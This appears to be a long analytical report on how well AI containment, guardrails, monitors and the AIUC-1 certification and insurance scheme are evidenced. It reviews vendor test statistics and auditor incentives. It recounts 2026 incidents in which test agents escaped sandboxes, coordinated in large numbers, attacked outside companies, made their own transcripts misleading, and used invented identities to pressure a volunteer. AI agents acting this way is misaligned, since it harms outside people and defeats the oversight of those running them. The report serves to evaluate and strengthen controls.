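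The attempts also may not be independent, because a model that writes hundreds of escape scenarios may well repeat itself. Suppose the 831 attempts were variations on 50 ideas, and a product that stopped one variation of an idea would almost certainly stop the others. The effective sample size would then be 50, and the bound would be about 6%.

Even with a perfect sample, the test would support only the claim that SecureAgent misses at most 0.36% of escape attempts (e) like those VectorCertain generated through the Claude API (C), when SecureAgent receives every action before it is executed (S). If a stronger agent made one in ten of its attempts by a method the scenarios did not include, the test would provide no information about those attempts, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from zero to just over 10%.

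VectorCertain could fairly argue that the opponent's intelligence hardly matters when an action's target is obvious, because SecureAgent treats any action aimed at the sandbox's boundary as suspect, whoever proposes it. But some permitted work also touches the boundary. SecureAgent's six false alarms came from legitimate operations that resembled escapes, such as authorised access to files on the host machine. The product therefore has to tell permitted work from escapes, which is harder when an agent can disguise an escape.

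To support what the name Mythos implies, a tester would have to run a comparably capable agent in a real sandbox with SecureAgent switched on, let it learn from each blocked attempt, and count how often it escaped.

### Guardrails with 95 to 98% accuracy

According to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, vendors routinely claim that their guardrails detect attacks with 95 to 98% accuracy or higher. Many of these figures come from tests on public collections of attack prompts, which include requests so crude that any competent guardrail should catch them. Vendors also use independent benchmarks, but they know the main ones well and have almost certainly made sure their products score highly on them. Customers can test a product themselves, but many lack the expertise and end up asking the vendor how to do it.

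Mindgard also says it has not yet seen a guardrail that can withstand attackers who adapt their methods. It has a commercial interest in this claim, because it sells security testing and advises buyers to hire independent testers. It doesn't name the products it tested or say how many attempts each bypass took. The customers who came to it after a disappointing experience also don't represent all customers. Its comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal goes too far, since a guardrail can do well on familiar prompts without anyone cheating. But Mindgard's account of where the figures come from is plausible, and a published comparison shows the same weaknesses in more detail.

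In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with guardrails from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. They drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests. Human reviewers then relabelled every entry, 852 as harmful and 166 as harmless. DKnownAI Guard blocked the highest share of harmful entries (96.5%) and allowed the highest share of harmless ones (90.4%).

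DKnownAI Guard's lead was small. Lakera's product blocked 95.3% of the 852 harmful entries, about ten fewer than DKnownAI Guard. AWS's product allowed 89.8% of the 166 harmless entries, one fewer than DKnownAI Guard, so a single disputed label could have erased that lead.

Li and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a block for each product. They counted any severity score above zero for Microsoft's product, but only high-confidence detections for Lakera's. Such choices affect the ranking, because a stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless text. Li and colleagues disclose these rules and acknowledge that even the best guardrail wrongly blocked about 10% of the harmless entries.

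Every entry in the test was a fixed piece of text, so nobody reworded a prompt after a guardrail had blocked it. The 96.5% therefore measures how well the product recognises attacks like those in public datasets, not how well it would stop a persistent attacker or a capable agent trying to get past the guardrail.

Accuracy is a poor summary of such results because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless entries. DKnownAI Guard's two rates combine to an accuracy of 95.5% in this test, within the range Mindgard describes. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 84%, because most of the entries were harmful.

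In real use, most requests are harmless. Suppose a business receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are attacks. At the rates in the test, the guardrail would stop 965 attacks, miss 35 and block about 96,000 harmless requests. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that their harmless entries were unusually hard to classify, so the real false-alarm rate should be lower. But even at 1%, the guardrail would block about ten harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Its accuracy would then be 99.0%, lower than the 99.9% of a guardrail that blocked nothing.

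VectorCertain's false alarms also show how much the choice of denominator matters. VectorCertain reports its six false alarms both as a rate of 0.60% and as a specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly allowed) of 96.4%. The first figure divides six by all 1,000 scenarios, including the 831 attacks, which could not have produced a false alarm. The second counts only the 169 legitimate operations and is equivalent to a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, six times as high. Both calculations are correct, but a buyer needs the second to estimate how often the product would interrupt similar legitimate work.

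A perfect detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it. After MITRE's 2024 tests of ordinary security software, Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* pointed out that some techniques in those tests, such as opening a command shell, can be innocent. A product that raised an alarm at every shell would detect all the attacks that used one, but it would also raise so many false alarms that its users would soon switch it off.

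### What a dashboard cannot count

After buying a product, a customer mostly learns about it from its dashboard, which shows how many alerts it raised or how many actions it blocked. If agents attempt N dangerous actions and the monitor misses a share m of them, the number of alerts, leaving false alarms aside, is

*alerts = N × (1 − m)*

The customer sees the number of alerts but doesn't know N or m. In the invented example below, a company upgrades its agent at the end of January.

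| Month | Dangerous actions attempted | Share missed | Alerts on the dashboard | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 10% | 45 | 5 |
| February, if the new agent behaves better | 10 | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| February, if the new agent is better at evasion | 90 | 90% | 9 | 81 |

The dashboard shows nine alerts in both versions of February, 80% fewer than in January. In one version the company is safer than before, but in the other it has 16 times as many undetected dangerous actions. A day with no alerts could likewise mean that nothing dangerous happened or that the monitor missed everything.

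Apollo's statement that its monitor blocks fewer than one action in a thousand is ambiguous in the same way, though Apollo also tested the monitor on a known number of failures. The problem is worst just after an upgrade, when N and m may both have changed and managers are most likely to look at the dashboard for reassurance.

A customer can estimate the monitor's miss rate, m, by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the agent's real ones. If the customer planted 50 in February and the monitor caught five, the monitor would be missing about 90% of actions like these. Nine real alerts would then suggest about 90 real attempts. The estimate will be too optimistic if the agent disguises its dangerous actions better than the customer disguises the imitations.

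Staff can also review a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. If February had 10,000 such sessions and 81 of them contained a missed action, a random sample of 300 would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of the 81. The reviewer would still have to recognise the action as dangerous, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable than the reviewer.

### Independent product tests

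An independent tester knows how many attacks it sent, so it can count those a dashboard omits. SecureIQLab, a security-testing company in Texas, launched an independent testing programme for guardrails in March 2026. The company said in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) that claims about these products had until then relied on vendors' own testing.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 32 test scenarios. The first 24 cover threats such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. The other eight check for false alarms, for example by giving the guardrail a security-training document that only discusses attacks. SecureIQLab combines automated attacks with human testers and uses each vendor's recommended default settings, because many customers do. Vendors may dispute preliminary results, but SecureIQLab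 makes the final decision.

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, 25% for one it logs but lets through, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. It sensibly penalises silent blocking, because security staff cannot investigate an attack they never hear about. But the combined score therefore doesn't show what share of attacks got through. If all attacks counted equally, a product that silently blocked every attack would score 75%, and so would one that blocked and logged three quarters of the attacks and neither blocked nor logged the rest. A buyer who worries mainly about containment would much prefer the first product, but would need separate figures for blocking and logging to identify it.

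The programme also covers only part of the market. SecureIQLab excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents, and its one scenario on unsafe agent actions is not meant to assess full agent systems. The results will be more useful to a business with a customer-service chatbot than to one that lets a capable agent run code for days.

SecureIQLab planned to publish results in time for Black Hat USA, a security conference held in August. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test's entry in the register of AMTSO, an industry standards body, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. No results appear to have been public by early October.

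SecureIQLab tested 12 web-application firewalls, which are related products that filter traffic to websites and online services. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, and the worst scored 35%. False alarms ranged from none to 275 on the same 1,452 harmless requests. Yet all 12 products scored above 90% for "Visibility and Analytics", including the one that scored 35% against prompt injection. A buyer who judged these products by the quality of their reporting would not have noticed the difference.

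SecureIQLab (2026) reported a similarly wide spread in a test of 12 ordinary cloud firewalls. Overall security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5% for products with similar marketing claims, and the average score against advanced evasion methods was 48.7%. These firewalls are not AI control products, but the result is a good reason not to assume that similar claims mean similar protection.

Independent testing can be slow: SecureIQLab finished the same test in October 2025 and published the results about five months later, in March 2026. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in that time. SecureIQLab (2026) acknowledges the problem, and its head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, warned that fixed test scripts go out of date before the results appear. He was promoting the company's platform, which uses AI agents to write and adapt its tests.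 Such a platform can keep the attacks current, but a published score still reflects the products and attackers at the time of the test.

NSS Labs, another testing company, published a white paper on guardrail testing in March 2026. According to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), the paper calls for tests that are independent, adversarial and close to real use, and encourages buyers to ask who tested a product and under what conditions. It proposes a method but reports no scores for particular products. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails themselves, so they know the products well but also have a stake in how testers measure them.

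### A vendor that publishes its doubts

Luthien (2026), a start-up that builds monitoring software for coding agents, has published a confidence level for each step of its plan. It has "higher" confidence that it can build the software, "medium" confidence that developers will use it, and "lower" confidence that it can adapt the software to more sophisticated and higher-risk uses.

Luthien also explains that the riskier uses depend on a weaker monitor checking a stronger model. The monitor is helped by the fact that recognising bad work is usually easier than producing it, and Luthien assumes that the gap between the two models will not grow large enough to cancel this advantage. It adds that frontier developers, who have to plan for an AI system that works against them as hard as it can, need a different strategy from ordinary customers, who have little patience for false alarms.

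Such candour is easier for Luthien than for an established vendor, because its product is at an early stage and it wrote the post to invite criticism of its plan rather than to sell the software. "Lower" is not a failure rate, and Luthien admits it has no data yet on how well the product works. But a customer who reads the post will at least know that good results with today's coding agents would not be enough to justify relying on the product for a more dangerous system.

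## What does a certificate or insurance policy for an AI agent establish?

AIUC-1 is the standard behind the certificates and insurance that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells for AI agents. The certificate is fairly good evidence that a company has put ordinary business safeguards around a particular agent and that outside testers have tried to break them. It is weak evidence about any more capable model the company installs later, and it was never meant to show how an agent would behave if it deliberately worked against its limits. The insurance covers some of the losses if the agent fails.

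### From requirements to insurance

AIUC launched the standard in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* The text has changed several times since. The July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC reproduced it that month in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

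A company that wants a certificate first chooses which agent to submit. According to Sigman (2026) in *What is AIUC-1?*, AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the company's practices and the standard and help close them. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. Next, AIUC runs simulated attacks on the agent, and the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. These steps usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC then reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

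The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass further technical tests every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails one of these tests, so a buyer can't tell how long a failing agent might keep its certificate. Mindgard also cautions against reading too much into the size of AIUC's library of more than 5,000 test scenarios, because many are variations on one technique, such as the same prompt injection in several languages. The scenarios' value depends on whether they suit the agent's tools.

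ElevenLabs, the first company to obtain insurance through the scheme, sells voice agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling. Its 5,835 tests covered 14 risk categories, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), prompt injection, security flaws, unauthorised actions and privacy, according to AI News' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. The article doesn't include the number of tests the agents failed. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents passed all of them, the failure rate in any one category could still be as high as about 0.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

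ElevenLabs' insurance policy covers what its AI agents do when customers deploy them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AI News lists hallucinations, data leaks, unauthorised actions and security vulnerabilities among the insured risks, but gives no price, exclusions or maximum payment. Without those terms, a customer can't tell how much of a serious loss the policy would cover.

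ElevenLabs told AI News that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, and that one customer's agent, which answers property enquiries, received its own certificate in four weeks. Reusing evidence about shared safeguards, such as the platform's moderation, makes sense. But each customer connects its agent to different tools and data, so the remaining requirements may cover most of what determines how much damage the agent could do.

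### Which safeguards the certificate implies

For each requirement, the standard lists controls that a company should adopt and often some that it may adopt. Several whole requirements are also optional. Which parts are optional matters a lot to a buyer worried about containment.

| Safeguard | Status in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Restricting the agent to approved services and tools | Expected |
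| Raising an alarm when the agent exceeds its permissions | Expected |
| Outside tests of unauthorised tool use every three months | Expected |
| Running the agent's code in a sandbox | Supplemental |
| Human approval before sensitive actions | Supplemental |
| Logs that reveal any tampering | Supplemental |
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Part of an optional requirement |

These are sensible priorities for an agent that books property viewings by phone. A company whose agent runs code for days would also want the supplemental safeguards, but it can hold the certificate without having them.

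The requirements also don't oblige AIUC to name the underlying model on the certificate. AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", and a description of such a system could omit the model. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the answer is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses. He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate has considerable freedom to choose what the auditor looks at.

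The published requirements do not make the certificate lapse when the company replaces the model. They require somebody in the company to approve the change after internal tests. These precautions are useful, but the company carries them out itself. A company that switched models the day after a quarterly test could run the new one for almost three months before an outside tester attacked it.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board stricter advice, recommending that banks reassess an AI system after any material change. Its list of such changes begins with the model, its version and its provider. AIUC also suggested recording which configuration the assessors examined and whether the system is now approved, suspended or due for reassessment. Such a record would be close to a range statement with an expiry condition. AIUC could follow its own advice by printing the model version on each certificate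 and suspending the certificate when the version changes.

Other assessors already have similar written rules. *Reports, Remediation and Reassessment*, from the AI Assurance Lab at a university medical school, lists a new model or system version first among the changes that may trigger reassessment. When an applicant fixes a fault the lab found, the lab, not the applicant, decides whether a limited retest is enough.

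The standard offers the least protection against an agent that tries to get around its own restrictions. Its adversarial tests cover attackers who feed the agent malicious instructions, and its misuse rules cover people who want help with hacking or weapons. Some requirements would still help. An agent that openly tried to reach a forbidden server should trigger an alarm, and the quarterly tests of tool use check for unauthorised actions whatever their cause. But the standard does not require anyone to check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it disguises harmful steps as routine work or tries to evade its monitor.

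For misuse in hacking, or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, the main evidence expected under the standard is test results from the model's developer. The auditor can confirm that such results exist. The certificate then passes on the developer's assurance without further testing, so certification would not reveal a dangerous ability that the developer overlooked.

AIUC-1 was thus never meant to establish that anyone can contain a frontier model or that the model's aims match its developer's, and AIUC doesn't claim otherwise. It told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that reliance on a few testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". It also warned that written records of a model's reasoning can give false assurance, because a model may not have reached its answer the way it describes.

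Organisations that promote the certificate describe it less carefully. The standards organisation BSI, in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, tells companies that it helps them demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that helped to develop the standard, began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. The announcement presents the mark as a way to identify "providers" with safe, secure and reliable agents. But the registry lists companies, while AIUC tests individual agents, so a buyer who sees the mark beside a company's name could easily assume that it covers all the company's agents, including new ones that AIUC has not tested.

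### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants close gaps, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to those who pass. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman argues this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an applicant, it may lose an insurance customer and have to admit that its own advice on closing the gaps was inadequate.

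The auditors are separate firms, but applicants choose among them, and they compete for repeat business. They may also help applicants prepare. Sensiba, for example, tells clients that an accredited auditor will work with them throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. Helping a client qualify makes it harder for an auditor to conclude that the client should fail.

Zeltser compares the scheme with credit ratings, which are paid for by the companies that issue the bonds. He partly blames this practice for the overly generous ratings before the 2008 crash. An agency that gave honest but unwelcome ratings risked losing customers to a more generous competitor, while investors suffered most of the losses from bad ratings. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has himself argued for independent testing. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies,"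 he told Goldman.

The founders reply that insurance corrects the incentive, because lenient certification would lead to losses on certified agents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argued that insurers want a standard strict enough to limit the accidents they pay for, but not so strict that nobody buys insurance. Kvist cited Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which set rules for buildings and inspected them, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers later funded and which tests electrical products.

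This is a serious argument, and it distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency that loses nothing when a bond fails, but it depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, which cites media reports, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission, while a licensed partner pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on the size of the claims. A bad year could therefore reduce AIUC's income and perhaps end the partnership, but AIUC would not have to pay the claims. The partner, which didn't write the standard, has the stronger reason to insist on strict tests.

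Insurance also gives a weaker incentive against catastrophes than against everyday mistakes, even for the company that pays the claims. Liability policies normally have a maximum payment, or limit. If an event of kind i has probability pᵢ in a year and causes damage Dᵢ, an insurer with a limit M expects to pay

*expected claims = p₁·min(D₁, M) + p₂·min(D₂, M) + …*

Suppose an AI agent has a 2% yearly chance of making a $500,000 mistake and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and is insured for up to $5 million. The expected damage from ordinary mistakes is $10,000 a year, all of it insured. The expected damage from the disaster is $1 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500 of that. A safeguard that halved the risk of the disaster would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year and save the insurer $250. One that halved the risk of ordinary mistakes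 would prevent only $5,000 of expected damage a year, but save the insurer all of it. An insurer that minimised its expected claims would therefore prefer the safeguard against ordinary mistakes, even though it prevents only a hundredth as much expected damage.

Claims data won't correct this quickly either. An insurer that sold 1,000 such policies for three years would have about a 74% chance of seeing no disaster, and might conclude that its standard was strict enough. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC does not rely on past claims, because AI changes too fast for them to be informative. Insurers can instead set prices using results from simulated attacks. This works better for new risks, but insurers can't use it to price failures that the tested model was unable to produce.

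The founders could answer that insurers worry about more than the average claim. If the 1,000 agents all ran on the same model and failed together, every policy could reach its limit at once, for a total of $5 billion. An insurer would therefore have good reason to find out which model each customer uses and to require a new test for each new version. But it could more cheaply exclude such failures from the policy. Customers would still have their certificates, and the insurer would no longer have a financial reason to prevent these failures.

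Kvist compared a highly capable agent to a brilliant chief executive who no longer makes basic errors of logic but could carry out a fraud on the scale of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. If he is right, the problem will get worse as AI improves, because losses will shift from frequent small mistakes, where insurance gives good incentives, to rare large ones, where it gives poor ones. The podcast's host conceded that the market may be unable to insure the largest risks, but argued that the government, which would end up paying for a catastrophe, still benefits from the standards and audits that insurance encourages. That may be true of safeguards that work against both kinds of failure, such as strict limits on an agent's permissions. It is less likely to be true of measures that prevent only catastrophes, since insurers have little reason to pay for them.

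### When the inspected company pays the inspector

The best evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly environmental audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for two years at 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. The rest kept the old arrangement.

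Plants in the new group no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor could not lose business by reporting bad news. Soon after the audits, technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat measurements earned more.

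Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported really was over the limit, so were at least 56% of the plants with a clean report. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report, since a plant picked at random was about as likely to be over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

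Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus. But the improvement shows that the auditors had already been capable of accurate work.

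AI companies' auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's were. They have reputations among large corporate customers to protect, and nobody has published evidence that AIUC's auditors or testers falsify results. The comparison is also imperfect because a second technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, while two competent testers may disagree about how hard an agent is to break. But that uncertainty gives an auditor who wants to please a client more room to be lenient. A narrow scope or an easy set of attacks could produce the result the client wanted without anyone falsifying it.

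A certificate can also mislead when the certifier is honest, because companies choose whether to apply. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), compared websites that carried a TRUSTe privacy seal with other websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the rest.

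Edelman attributes this pattern to adverse selection. A site with a doubtful reputation gains more from a seal than one people already trust, so if the requirements are easy to meet, doubtful sites are the most eager to apply. The seal need not have made any site worse. TRUSTe's requirements also dealt mainly with whether a site had a privacy policy and followed it, so a site could meet them and still send its users spam. Visitors who assumed the seal covered everything a site might do to them were relying on it outside its validated range. Edelman found no such pattern for a seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation that screened applicants more strictly.

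AIUC's tests probably discourage some weak applicants, because they cost money and an agent can fail them. The first applicants are also large, well-known companies that have less need of a certificate to appear respectable. Adverse selection would become more likely if buyers began to demand the certificate and applicants could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow scope. AIUC could test for adverse selection by comparing the incident rates of certified agents with those of similar agents whose owners never applied.

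The insurer that pays the claims could also adapt the Gujarat design to AI agents without waiting for a law. It could assign each applicant an auditor at random and pay all auditors from a fund to which applicants contribute in advance. It could hire a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests, using attacks that neither the applicant nor the first team had seen, and pay a bonus to testers who had missed little. This would remove most of the reward for leniency. A buyer would still not know how the agent would behave with a more capable model unless the second team tested that model too.

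## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, acknowledged that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Only OpenAI reported that agents had defeated a working boundary. In the tests run by Irregular, a start-up that frontier developers hire to stress-test their models, the machines had internet access by mistake, while AISI allowed internet access on purpose.

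A containment failure is direct evidence about a control's validated range when the system defeated a boundary that was actually in place, because it shows what the system could do against that protection. If the boundary was missing, the failure shows only how long people can go on trusting a protection that isn't there.

| Tests | What staff believed | What was true | Time until they found out | How they found out |
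|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Agents could use the network only to install software | Agents had reached the internet | One team noticed at about the same time, but OpenAI took 55 days to discover that its agents had attacked an outside company | The team saw an agent use the internet; the attack came to light through a later alert, after the victim had disclosed it |
| Anthropic's, run with Irregular | The test machines had no internet access | The machines had internet access | 12 to 16 weeks | A review of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
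| AISI's | Open internet access was an acceptable risk | Agents used it to target real people | About three days | General security monitoring |

### The boundary that agents defeated

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure its models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and relied on a sandbox. In July OpenAI described the sandbox as a "highly isolated environment" where agents could use the network only to install software through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company "had tested and validated this sandbox", but does not specify which models were used in the testing.

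According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training first got around the restriction on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but incident-response leaders did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

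Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

The June alarm came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so failed detection alone doesn't explain the delay. A monitor's catch rate overstates the protection it gives if staff don't act on its alarms. If a monitor catches 95% of dangerous episodes but staff stop the agent after only half of the alarms, 47.5% of the episodes end early.

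The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that they were outside the range the sandbox had been validated for. The rebuilt service also failed quickly, which suggests that the problem was larger than one flaw. The model mainly responsible was an experimental one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, but with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

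The number of agents and their ability to communicate also mattered, not just the models' ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 86%, and if agents can communicate, that one can help many others get out. Testing a sandbox with one agent at a time would not reveal this risk.

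The choice of tasks mattered too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, in some cases far more than its customers can buy. If a vendor tested a sandbox using only solvable tasks and short runs, few agents might try to get out, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that the sandbox could contain agents that did try.

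Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. Their counts are estimates because they relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

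In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record of their own actions misleading in places, though only on a small scale. This matters for any monitor that reads transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Both can be true, because a log can accurately record what an agent submitted and still mislead a reader about what happened next.

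### Boundaries that did not exist

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while searching for hidden information on a fictional company's network. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed this. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

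Claude used basic methods and an open connection, so these incidents show almost nothing about how capable a model must be to defeat a sandbox. They do show why a missing boundary can go unnoticed for months. Only one run in about 23,500 led to a break-in, so staff would have found no reason to doubt the boundary in most of the records. If they had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six break-ins. Trying to open an outside website from each test machine would have been a much better check. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating the machines' internet connections before testing would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

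Several of Irregular's other clients had similar problems. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during another test, although their instructions ruled out internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular after its model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems. Willison (2026) noted a report that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, an incident Google confirmed months later. When several developers rely on one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can undermine all of their assurances.

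Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the cases that were public at the time to one issue in a single test scenario, and says the company resolved it before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. Irregular also said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google confirmed its cases later. It is unclear whether Google's cases had the same cause.

Outsiders can't easily check Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that the account included no dates and no total number of incidents. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told the publication.

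One of Irregular's lessons is still useful. After a tester designs a scenario, somebody may register a web address that matches its fictional company. This would not explain why the machines were online, but it shows that a test's setting can change even if nobody alters the product or the model.

### A judgement that outlived the models it was made for

AISI's case is different because its staff knew that the agents could reach the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents this access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

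Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. AISI's general security monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents during the test. Such a monitor might have caught them sooner.

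The results were quite different for different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A tester who tried only the other five models would have seen nothing wrong, although 44 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 6.6% at 95% confidence. The difference may come from the models' training rather than their capability. Errors in some instructions led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task by permitted means, which may have encouraged them to look for other ways. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

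AISI's original judgement may well have been right for the models it had in mind, but it went out of date. If AISI had attached an expiry condition, the arrival of Mythos 5 would have required staff to decide again whether to leave internet access open.

Anthropic's incidents give some reason to hope that newer models will cause fewer such problems. The oldest model involved, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. But Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Mythos 5, though newer than Opus 4.7, correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then found reasons to dismiss the suspicion. Even if the trend is real, AISI is right that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

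### Did properly configured sandboxes hold?

People who sell or rely on sandboxes could read these events as mostly good news. On this view, people made mistakes with settings and permissions, but properly configured sandboxes worked in every case except OpenAI's. Irregular made part of this argument when it stressed that its cases did not involve a sandbox escape, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

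AISI's case fits this reading only weakly. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of its systems, and none got out. But AISI also reports that none tried to, so the incident did not test the virtual machines.

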